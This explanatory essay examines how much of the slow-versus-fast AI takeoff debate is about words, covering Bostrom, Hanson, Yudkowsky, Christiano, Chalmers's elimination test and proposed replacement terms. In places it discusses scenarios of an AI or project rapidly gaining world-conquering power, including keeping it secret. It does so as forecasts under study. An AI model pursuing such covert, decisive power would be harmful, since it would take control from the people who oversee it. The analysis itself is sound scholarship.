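# Slow and fast AI takeoff: how much of the dispute is about words

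## What takeoff means and how to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that has modest influence on the world to AI that transforms or dominates it. Writers disagree about how long the transition will take and whether it will be gradual or abrupt. The answers affect how much warning people would get and whether developers could test weaker systems and learn from mistakes before the decisive systems arrived. The disagreement is hard to follow because writers use "slow", "fast", "soft" and "hard" to mean different things.

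### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the thinking work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. *Timelines* are estimates of how far off a given milestone, such as AGI, is from today. The length of takeoff is a separate quantity. Someone may think that AGI is forty years off and that superintelligence will follow within a week, or that AGI is two years off and superintelligence will take another twenty.

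Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI. The strength of this feedback can vary. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with a small calculation. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvements come about 1.0005 times as fast, and the effect takes a long time to become noticeable. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts and ran most of their day, making all of those products 10% better might make the staff close to 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to matter. Bostrom calls the point where a system's own work drives most of its further improvement *crossover*.

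Bostrom also supplied the best-known scale for takeoff. He measures the time from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", an intellect vastly greater than all of present-day humanity put together. A takeoff is *slow* if this takes decades or centuries, *moderate* if it takes months or years, and *fast* if it takes minutes to days. A slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test each system before they built a stronger one. A fast takeoff would leave almost no time for either. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. His argument starts from the formula that a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. The formula is true by definition, so the forecast depends on what one assumes about effort and resistance.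 The guide's author was not persuaded, and thought the most controversial step was the assumption that a human-level machine would either already be close to crossover or improve explosively before reaching it.

Bostrom's scale measures only calendar time. Suppose the trip from human level to strong superintelligence takes three years in two different worlds. In one, systems improve a little every month. In the other, almost nothing happens for thirty-five months and then a single system leaps ahead. The scale classes both as *moderate*, although people would have very different chances to prepare. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post that compares the rival definitions, describes a proposal by Tobias Baumann that doesn't rely on calendar time alone. Baumann would track the share of the world's economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems, and would allow time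 to be adjusted for how fast the economy or society is changing.

Authors also define the start and end of takeoff differently. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes takeoff as the change from a small source of influence to an overwhelming one, and adds that the criteria for whether it has occurred are "generally ambiguous". If AI became a minor force in the economy in year 0, reached human level in year 9 and outthought humanity in year 10, takeoff would have lasted ten years by the AI Impacts description and one year by Bostrom's. The labels also differ. *AI Takeoff*, the reference entry on the forum LessWrong, calls a takeoff "soft" if an AGI improves itself over years or decades, so a five-year takeoff is soft there and moderate in Bostrom's book.

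### The debate of 2008

The current argument grew out of a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected AI to arrive as farming and industry had, through many improvements by many people. He cited Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had publicly demonstrated the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never gained a dominant position. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky expected a sharp break from past growth, known in the debate as "foom". In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from that December, he compared ordinary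 progress to a bond that pays a fixed return, so that gains grow in a straight line (*y* = *mt*). He compared self-improvement to putting every payment into more bonds (*dy*/*dt* = *my*), which gives exponential growth. He argued that an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would create many such feedback loops at once. The process should then either die out or explode, in his view, because a smooth middle course would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Hanson answered that in any economy dozens of factors speed one another up and others damp them, and that the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare shifts to a faster rate.

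Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far a single project could pull ahead of everyone else, so "slow versus fast" is a poor summary of their dispute. Hanson described Yudkowsky's thesis as one AI growing from unimportance to world-conquering strength in about a week, but Yudkowsky replied that his argument would hold just as well if this growth, or "foom", took two years. Hanson had argued elsewhere that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, which is why *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* warns against calling his view "slow". Hanson pointed out that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long. Their in-person debate in 2011 was also about concentration of power, specifically whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion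 would dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

### Verbal disputes and the elimination test

Early in the 2008 exchange, Hanson listed the conditions under which one competitor would come to dominate all others, and called an innovation that led to this "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected because he used "unFriendly" to describe an AI's goals and conduct, so an AI that overpowered everyone but harmed nobody would be Friendly in his sense. Hanson reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky then accepted every item on the list and added several of his own.

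Philosophers call a disagreement like that one verbal. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (*Philosophical Review*, 2011) gives an account of such disagreements and a way to detect them. It begins with a story from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. Onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they agree on every movement the two make. He does if "go round" means passing to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its right side, behind it and at its left.

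On Chalmers's account, a dispute over a sentence is wholly verbal when it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. It is partly verbal when it arises partly from a disagreement about meaning and partly from a disagreement about the world. He offers this as an approximation, and other philosophers have looked for a better one. *Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins 2013) points out problems with the existing accounts and proposes a replacement. Chalmers's practical test, which he calls the method of elimination, does not require a perfect definition.

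1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree, where that disagreement is part of what they were arguing about and is not itself verbal.
3. If such a sentence exists, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by, and the parties can argue about that. If none exists, the dispute was wholly verbal.

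If James's onlookers couldn't use the phrase "go round", they would have nothing left to argue about. In a different version of the story, one onlooker believes that the squirrel sat still, the other believes that it kept turning to face the man, and they still mean different things by "go round". This dispute is only partly verbal, because without the phrase they can still disagree about whether the squirrel moved. A film of the scene would settle that question. If it shows a motionless squirrel, the man went round it in both senses and the whole dispute is over. If it shows a moving one, they agree about what the squirrel did but still disagree about whether to call what the man did "going round" it.

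The same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between two people and a factual one between two others, depending on what else each pair agrees about. Agreement can be verbal too. Two people may both say that takeoff will be slow without noticing that one means decades and the other means four years.

When people dispute what something is, Chalmers recommends splitting the word in two. If one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices, we can call the first freedom₁ and the second freedom₂, then ask whether the two people disagree about either. They might disagree, for instance, about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If a term in that new sentence is also ambiguous, as "moral responsibility" may be, we ban that term and repeat the test. The test can fail when a language has no other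 words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral term available, banning it would make a real moral disagreement impossible to state. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English, and takeoff is unlikely to be one, since we can replace "slow" with dates, output figures and descriptions of what machines can do.

### When a quarrel over a word has stakes

A verbal dispute is sometimes worth continuing. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a philosophical dispute merely verbal implies that the parties should declare it over. But Chalmers himself notes that a court may have to settle what counts as "murder" or "marriage", and that whether a community calls an act "torture" can change its attitude to the act, even if a philosopher has neatly separated the word's senses.

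Philosophers call it metalinguistic negotiation when people argue about how to use a word by using it. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, open with R. M. Hare's case of a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. Both sides use "good" as a general word of praise, but they praise different people and deeds. Philosophers have commonly reasoned that since such speakers plainly disagree, they must mean the same thing by the word. Plunkett and Sundell reject that inference. They argue that speakers can mean different things and still disagree, because the disagreement may be over what the word ought to mean. Speakers seldom say that this is what they are arguing about. Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell explain in *Generics and Metalinguistic Negotiation* that they argue the point implicitly, each using the word in the way they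 favour. For example, two doctors who agree on every measurement may dispute whether a condition is a "disease" because insurers pay for diseases.

How much this explains is disputed. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. If that is right, anyone who says that people are disagreeing over a word must also explain why the choice of word matters. For takeoff, that is fairly easy to explain. Two researchers with identical forecasts could still disagree about whether to call a four-year upheaval slow, because an official who hears "slow" may conclude that there are decades to spare. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes a similar complaint in its title. Evidence about how listeners understand the word might settle such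 a disagreement, but measurements of AI progress could not.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano has since replaced Hanson as the leading gradualist. Christiano is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky, his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. In that post, Christiano called takeoff "slow" if world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and thinks that AI will probably destroy the world. In late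 2021 the two men debated takeoff in several blog posts and a few hours of online chat, with Christiano defending gradual change and Yudkowsky defending abrupt change.

Christiano's four-year doubling and the two-year foom that Yudkowsky was willing to accept in 2008 measure different things, but they differ by only two years, and both are much shorter than the decades Bostrom calls *slow*. How much would Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree about if neither could say "slow" or "fast", and whom does the evidence favour on the remaining disagreements?

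## Christiano's view: gradual change that ends extremely fast

Christiano defends "slow" takeoff, but he thinks an intelligence explosion, meaning a burst of AI-driven progress that ends in superintelligence, is very likely. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is about what the world will look like just before that explosion, not whether it will happen.

Christiano describes the other side as expecting the world just before AGI to look much like it did in 2018. On that view, weaker AI systems may have been useful but are insignificant compared with AGI, and growth in world output jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%, a rate at which output doubles about every ten and a half weeks. Christiano expects the world to spend some time at 30% in between. He thinks incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that very powerful AI has already made strange, where most people are probably already alarmed.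 This is why his slogan is that slower takeoff means faster progress.

The forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reproduces part of an interview in which Christiano said that people who work on AI safety roughly agree that progress will probably have exploded by the time human-level AI exists. He can accept that a superhuman system dropped into a world with no other AI might well improve itself at enormous speed, but he denies that the first such system will appear in a world like that.

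### Why weaker systems should matter first

The argument's first premise is that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because the worse one is easier to build. The second is that the slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both hold, the transformation will be well under way before the strongest systems exist.

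Ordinary technology gives the first premise considerable support. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that if a team can do something well after a year, it can usually do it a little less well after 0.9 years, because most technologies combine many small innovations and still work somewhat without a few of them. Guns, for example, started out worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Each new component appeared fairly quickly, but guns became more useful without a great leap as muskets and then rifles followed.

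The second premise is harder to defend. A machine could contain nearly all the ideas of a later, world-changing machine and still be of little use. Christiano answers that developers optimise for usefulness. A feature of a technology that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, because large improvements may have been overlooked. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but has never set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally notices, sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions of units. Christiano argues on the same grounds that the leap from chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide to AI, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. AI companies, by contrast, want their systems to be useful from the start. If a small change would make a product ten times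 better, they have a strong incentive to find it early, so usefulness should rise gradually.

Christiano argues that the profit motive should also produce intermediate steps. If a project could raise $X to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of absurd profits. The same reasoning applies to military power. Anyone whose AGI would give them a decisive advantage has to worry about a rival who spent less, got a smaller but still large advantage sooner, and used it to take what they had.

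Christiano said more about what this depends on when he and Yudkowsky argued over the essay in an online chat on 14 September 2021, published as *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players and that Yudkowsky regards as a plain break in the trend. Christiano thought that such a jump happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that it was still worth only a few years of ordinary progress. It is easier to improve things that people have spent little on. He put current spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and on hardware research at around $100 billion, and expected these amounts to grow into the trillions before the decisive systems arrived, by which point a newcomer would have to outdo an entire industry.

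He also named circumstances in which he would move towards Yudkowsky's view. One was if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year. Another was if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. In the second case, he thought a hard takeoff very likely. His gradualism therefore depends on people noticing valuable uses of AI and acting on them promptly, as well as on the technology.

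### Where a jump might come from

Christiano spends most of the essay considering possible sources of a sudden jump, and he nearly always replies that something intermediate will come first. Some critics of gradualism suggest that AGI needs a missing insight, a "secret sauce" without which nothing works. Christiano thinks this has rarely happened with other technologies and that past applications of AI depended relatively little on single key insights. He asks those who disagree to name the historical examples they have in mind.

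Christiano rejects a comparison between a weak AI and a person with a handicap that shrinks each year until it vanishes. In this comparison, the AI lacks universality, the ability to go on learning without help until it can do almost anything, and gains it suddenly on the day the handicap vanishes. Christiano argues that if universality is so helpful, designers will want it as early as they can get it and will accept a slower or more expensive system to have it. The first universal systems would therefore be weak. He even suspects that people could build a universal AI already but don't bother because it would be hopelessly slow, though he says his argument doesn't depend on this.

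Christiano also expects deployment to speed up gradually. Businesses take years to adopt today's AI, and a very powerful AI might put itself to work at once, but he says there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time to deploy.

Christiano likewise expects no great leap in output when the last human leaves a process. A slow human worker will no longer hold up the fast machines, but he expects humans to be adding only a little by then. Suppose a breakthrough in AI research takes 1,000 hours of human work today. If AI brings this down to 100 hours, then to one, and then to a few seconds, removing the last few seconds makes hardly any difference. This argument depends on AI being able to do part of a researcher's job before it can do all of it. If AI were no help with the hard parts until it could do the whole job, the hours would stay near 1,000 and then drop to zero.

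Christiano applies the same argument to recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so it will speed up research slightly, then significantly, then radically. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that Bostrom's diagram of takeoff has two kinks. The curve steepens once when a machine reaches human level and again at crossover, when the machine takes over most of its own improvement. Christiano's curve ends up just as steep, but it steepens continuously because he doesn't expect self-improvement to become possible all at once.

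In the chat he argued that if AI is gradually getting better at AI research, it should overtake human researchers when it is about as productive as they are. Progress would then still be running at roughly the pace humans can manage, and AI might take about a year to become twice as impactful. He asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. If the system that ends the world can "foom" in a day, a system that could do it in a month should have existed years earlier and would have ended the world first.

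This reasoning would fail if self-improvement had a threshold. Systems just below it would make a few improvements and then stall, while systems just above it would keep improving. Christiano considers this objection a restatement of the universality argument. He is more hesitant about the suggestion that understanding of the world tends to "click" all at once, and says he doesn't yet understand the argument and is unsure whether it has merit.

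He concludes that all these considerations are compatible with continuous change. That is a fair reply to the claim that a jump must happen, but it does less to show that one won't. For that he relies on the record of other technologies, though he grants that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* traces exceptions to two causes. The first is that few people are working on a problem, so a small team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did with powered flight. The second is that the physics allows no halfway version. A fission chain reaction needs many things in place at once, so no amount of investment would have produced a series of weak but steadily improving ones. Christiano's point about trillions of dollars addresses the first cause well but not the second. We would have to study intelligence itself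 to learn whether it is more like guns or like fission.

### The four-year criterion

Christiano states his prediction of slow takeoff in terms of world output, which he considers a good barometer for other effects of AI, including large military advantages. He expects output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, to double over eight years before it first doubles in two, and so on.

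The four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling begins, so the two periods cannot overlap. One early reader missed this and took the criterion to be true by definition. If output grows slowly for three years and then doubles in the fourth, it has more than doubled over a four-year period that started before the one-year doubling. If overlap were allowed, any explosion in a growing economy, however sudden, would therefore count as "slow".

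Doubling times are easier to grasp as annual growth rates. If output doubles in *T* years at a steady rate, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

In the 2021 chat, Christiano put recent world growth at 3–4% a year. Even his "slow" takeoff requires the world economy to average about five or six times that rate for four years, and then speed up again. He says the systems that come just before the strongest ones could produce growth of perhaps 50% a year, which would double output in about 20 months. He thinks going from 50% to 100% growth will probably take years, rather than months or decades.

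Any sharp line will separate some cases that hardly differ. In both invented worlds below, growth is steady within each year and was slower before the first year.

| | World A: growth | World A: output at year's end | World B: growth | World B: output at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Year 1 | 10% | 1.10 | 5% | 1.05 |
| Year 2 | 15% | 1.27 | 10% | 1.16 |
| Year 3 | 25% | 1.58 | 20% | 1.39 |
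| Year 4 | 35% | 2.13 | 35% | 1.87 |
| Year 5 | 100% | 4.27 | 100% | 3.74 |

In World A, output grows by a factor of 2.13 in the first four years. The four-year doubling is complete before the fifth year begins, so the takeoff is "slow". In World B, output grows by a factor of only 1.87 in those four years, and no earlier four-year period did better, so the takeoff is "fast". Yet the worlds differ by only five percentage points of growth in each of the first three years. People in both would live through a huge boom and then see the economy double in a year. Anyone in World B who had prepared for a "fast" takeoff that came without warning would have prepared for the wrong thing.

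The label is more informative for worlds far from the dividing line between slow and fast. If growth stays at 3% until the year in which output doubles, takeoff is "fast" by a wide margin, and hardly anyone will have had any warning from economic statistics. If output doubles over eight years, then four, then two, then one, takeoff is clearly "slow", and the one-year doubling begins fourteen years after the acceleration started.

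### Gradual need not mean long

Christiano describes AI as a faster step in the hyperbolic growth the world is already experiencing. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so output growing at a steady 3% a year doubles every 23 years. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doublings converge on a definite date.

In the 2021 chat he gave an example of what this might mean for AI research. Suppose that AI makes the whole field move twice as fast. It might take another six months for AI to double the speed again, and then three months. Later that evening he spoke of doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. He was illustrating continuous acceleration, and did not offer the figures as a forecast. If the pattern continues, the total time is

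12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 24 months.

Research runs at twice its starting speed after 12 months, four times after 18, eight times after 21 and sixteen times after 22½. The tenth doubling, which brings it to 1,024 times the starting speed, would end about 17 hours before the two years are up. No real process can double forever, and shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would break the pattern at some point. Until then, the growth contains no jump. Every system has a predecessor half as good, which is all that gradualism requires, though the predecessor arrives a year earlier at the beginning and only a few days earlier near the end.

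On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest. The face is gradual and continuous, in that each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but it is too steep to ski down safely. Much of the reassurance people take from the word "gradual" depends on how long each step takes. In Christiano's series, someone who hopes to study each system for six months before building the next could do so only once or twice.

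The formula for hyperbolic growth also shows that such growth always meets the four-year criterion. If output is proportional to 1/(*t*\* − *t*), where *t*\* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output, then output doubles each time the remaining time halves. The doubling between eight and four years before *t*\* takes four years, and the next, between four and two years before *t*\*, takes two. The first one-year doubling begins two years before *t*\*, which is two years after the four-year doubling ended. To fail the criterion, the economy would have to accelerate considerably faster than a hyperbola.

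A smooth process can do that. In the chat, Christiano pictured total output as a sum, *x* + *y*, in which the AI part *y* grows faster than the human part *x*, and noted that the total speeds up rather quickly around the point where the two are equal. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output multiplies by 2.5 every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is 200 and the total is 300. Four years earlier the total was about 105, so it has nearly tripled and takeoff is "slow". Now suppose AI output quadruples every year instead. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 50 and the total is 150. Four years earlier the total was barely above 100, so it has grown by only half and takeoff is "fast", even though AI output grew by a constant factor throughout.

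Christiano could be right that change will be gradual and still fail his own criterion if AI's contribution grows quickly from a small base. The criterion tests both his claim about the nature of AI progress and a guess about its pace. AI research could also double in speed several times within 24 months while the need for factories, power lines and building permits kept world output close to its old path.

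### The historical record

Christiano originally said he set his threshold roughly to break any plausible historical precedent, so that a "fast" takeoff would be quicker, relative to what came before it, than any economic transition on record. We can check this over longer periods by asking whether output has ever doubled in *n* years without first completing a doubling in 4*n* years or less.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports such a check, using Wikipedia's estimates of world output, which rely mostly on a series that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998. For each date, the researchers calculated how long output had taken to double and looked for an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. They found two exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before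 doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of farming, and the records show no earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

The second finding is less certain because the records for that period are sparse. AI Impacts supports it with a rough extrapolation. Towards the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling would have required growth of $1.8 billion. At that pace, the doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, or longer if growth had been slower earlier.

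There was also a near miss after 1300, when output doubled in three centuries after not doubling over the previous 1,200 years. This doubling doesn't qualify because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth looks like a recovery.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. It changed how people lived more than almost anything since farming, but it was "slow" on this measure. A reader who takes the word literally would not guess that it covers a similar transition compressed into a few years.

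The two exceptions rest on estimates for the very distant past. The early figures appear to combine population estimates with the assumption that output per person barely changed, so the economic doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC is more or less a doubling of the estimated population. The exceptions also fall in adjacent periods and may belong to a single long transition. Still, the record no longer supports the claim that such a fast acceleration would be unprecedented. When someone pointed this out to Christiano, he conceded that he had been wrong. He remained somewhat sceptical of the data and suspected that later revisions would make the accelerations look smaller, but he accepted that a factor of four would still not look especially extreme. He then said that a "fast" takeoff would probably resemble the agricultural revolution, sped up ten thousand times, and gave it a probability of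 about 30%.

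## The objection that "slow" is the wrong word

Christiano puts the chance of a "fast" takeoff at about 30%. He expects a "slow" one, in which the world economy doubles in four years and soon afterwards in one. People have objected to the word "slow" since he first used it, because readers who take it to mean a leisurely transition will misjudge how much time there is to prepare.

### What readers hear

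In 2018 a commenter on *Takeoff speeds* wrote that "slow takeoff" brought to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades, if not centuries, and society has had plenty of time to adapt. Christiano's scenario unfolds over a few years, and he warned in the post that people could easily fail to prepare for it. Another early reader thought the phrase vaguely suggested that the usual institutions would handle AI and nobody needed to worry.

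The LessWrong writer Raemon made the fullest version of this complaint in 2024, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, and had confused this with long timelines. The mistake was easy to make because Christiano happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later one. Raemon thinks the word has made people on the forum misunderstand each other's arguments for years, and expects it to do more harm among policymakers, who will hear "slow" and plan for a distant event.

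One commenter on the post remembered people who dismissed Yudkowsky's view as science fiction and recommended Christiano's "slow" takeoff as the sensible alternative. The commenter used to tell them that Christiano had in mind something like the Industrial Revolution a hundred times faster, which would take a year and a half if the original took 150 years. Another commenter thought Christiano expected more like five to ten years. Even so, the people in the story seem to have preferred his view partly for the poor reason that it sounded moderate.

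The words are no clearer outside the forum. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, the newsletter writer daveshap uses "fast takeoff" to mean a few years of ramp-up followed by a couple of years in which businesses adopt the technology. This is close to what Christiano calls "slow". Daveshap adds that for some sceptics, a slow takeoff would mean that true AGI is decades away, which is the confusion of takeoff speed with timelines that Raemon complains about.

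Older scales don't settle whether "slow" is the right word. A takeoff of a few years is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count years or decades as slow. Both scales measure from the point when a machine reaches roughly human level, and Christiano's four-year doubling could end before then. A takeoff that is "slow" by his criterion might then go from human level to superintelligence in three days, which Bostrom would call fast.

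There is good evidence that readers misunderstand the phrase, but its harm to policy is still a guess, because nobody in the discussion produced a case of a policy that went wrong because of it. Raemon offered to bet that the phrase would have real-world consequences. A commenter was willing to bet against it, depending on the terms, and suggested asking whether the US president would use the phrase in a speech. Raemon was thinking of something less visible, such as an adviser who reads a report by someone who read a confused report. The commenter wanted at least an official document, and the two never agreed on terms.

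### Does slower takeoff mean faster progress?

Christiano's slogan, "slower takeoff means faster progress", is itself confusing. He illustrates it with a graph of AI's impact over time. The "slow" curve starts rising early and stays above the "fast" curve until superintelligence is close, when the "fast" curve rises steeply to meet it. So at any date before then, AI has changed the world more if takeoff is "slow".

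In a published 2021 chat with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky called this slogan disingenuous, objecting that it treats the date on which superintelligence becomes reachable as the same for both sides. That date depends on how AI improves, which is what the two sides disagree about. People who believe in slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. In the graph he considered correct, the "slow" curve starts to rise a little before the "fast" one peaks, climbs gently and reaches its own peak later.

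Some invented figures show how both graphs can be accurate. Impact is on a scale where 100 is the level reached with superintelligence.

| Year | Abrupt takeoff | Gradual takeoff, same end date | Gradual takeoff, later end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2033 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 2035 | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| 2036 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| 2039 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 2042 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If superintelligence arrives in 2036 either way, a world with a gradual takeoff is ahead of one with a fast takeoff in every earlier year, which fits Christiano's slogan. If the gradual takeoff ends in 2042 while the fast one still ends in 2036, the gradual world is ahead only briefly, around 2035, and then behind for six years.

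Christiano's comparison is right for his purpose of describing the world just before superintelligence, but it is a poor way to compare two people's forecasts from the present. If AI has little effect on the economy today, someone who expects a gradual takeoff must think superintelligence is at least some years off, since the intermediate stages haven't happened yet, while someone who expects an abrupt takeoff can think it will arrive next month. On this point, Yudkowsky's graph is the more natural picture of the disagreement as it stood in 2021.

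Raemon also weakly expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average than sharp ones, which is why the post's title says that "slow" takeoff may be faster. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI helps build the next, so the help accumulates over the whole period, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end. One commenter replied that a smooth takeoff could still take longer if the small early improvements didn't compound until late.

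The post reprints a graph that Raemon drew in response to Christiano's essay. The curve for Christiano's view starts to climb near the left-hand edge, while the curve for fast takeoff stays low until later and then climbs more steeply. One reader said that Christiano's "slow" looked like a faster timeline but a longer takeoff. That description is clearer than the slogan because it specifies which quantity is shorter and which is longer. The slogan leaves open whether superintelligence arrives sooner, later or on the same date, and a good argument about how gradual takeoff will be doesn't settle that.

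### The case for keeping the word

Some people find "slow" natural. One commenter looked at Raemon's curves and thought the less steep one was obviously slower. Speed is the slope of the curve, not the date of arrival. If you could drive from Los Angeles to New York starting on Monday, or fly there on Friday, it would be odd to call flying slower because you would arrive later.

Raemon answered with an analogy in which a friend calls to ask how soon you can be in New York, and you reply that the fastest flight gets in at five and the slowest at two. You might be right about the speeds of the planes, but your friend wanted to know when to expect you. Conversations about AI nearly always begin with how soon it will come, so listeners assume that "fast" means "soon".

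The commenter agreed that this could confuse people, but said that the speed of the journey sometimes matters most. If you are taking an ice cream cake to a party, you care how long it spends out of the freezer, so a train that arrives at five may be better than a car that arrives at two if the train trip is shorter. On this view, takeoff is similar because the length of the dangerous period matters as well as its date. The commenter still ended up with a lower opinion of the terminology.

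The slope defence justifies "slow" only as a comparison. A path that passes through 30% annual growth on the way to 3,000% is slower than one that jumps there from 3%, but that doesn't make it slow by any ordinary standard. Christiano was comparing his view with that of colleagues who expected something far more sudden. When one early reader doubted that others used the terms this way, Christiano acknowledged that some people use "slow takeoff" for the stronger claim that there will never be an intelligence explosion, but he thought this usage was unusual among the people he was addressing. His word made sense among people who all expected an upheaval, but became misleading once it reached people who didn't.

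Another defence of "slow" is that "continuous", the obvious replacement, describes smoothness but not speed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, and more likely if timelines are short. One reader kept taking "slow, continuous takeoff" to mean a continuous takeoff with long timelines, and asked why the post hadn't just said "continuous". The reply was that speed and smoothness are separate dimensions. The reader then realised that the post's graphs also involved a third quantity, the time from today until takeoff finishes, and suggested spelling out all three.

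The distinction between speed and continuity is sound. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook from the French research centre CeSIA, also treats them as separate factors and distinguishes both from timelines. The distinction is a reason to have one word for duration and another for shape, but it doesn't support using "slow" for shape, as many people had understood Christiano to be doing.

The most worrying objection to reforming the vocabulary is that people may be confused about the things themselves, which new words won't fix. Raemon's discussion contains some evidence for this. A commenter said that the important quantity was the time between the first AI able to transform the world and AI that is far beyond humans at everything. Raemon tentatively suggested that "smooth takeoff/long timelines" already captured it. The commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose that the only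 way to build superintelligence is to train a system with 10^34 arithmetic operations, and that the first transformative AI needs 3 × 10^33, about a third as many. Both might be decades off, but once developers could afford the smaller amount, they might need only another year to reach the larger one. Timelines would be long and progress smooth, but takeoff would be short. Raemon had objected to the old word for years and preferred a clearer one, but still confused two of the quantities.

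### The substitutes and their faults

According to a footnote in Raemon's post, Raemon had tried to write it three years earlier but stalled over whether to recommend "smooth" and "sharp" or "soft" and "hard". This time Raemon published without a firm choice and let readers vote. At one point the leading options were "smooth" or "gradual" against "sharp" or "abrupt", but every proposal drew an objection.

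| Proposed terms | In their favour | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth / sharp | Fairly intuitive | Give no duration; "smooth" may sound reassuring |
| Soft / hard | Have the longest history | "Soft" still suggests that people will have time to adapt |
| Continuous / discontinuous | Describe the shape directly | Too many syllables for people to keep using |
| Long / short | Describe the duration directly | Too easily confused with long and short timelines |
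| External / internal | Name where progress happens | Build a theory about the mechanism into the label |
| Economic / atomic | Name what each side expects to happen first | Fit only the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky |
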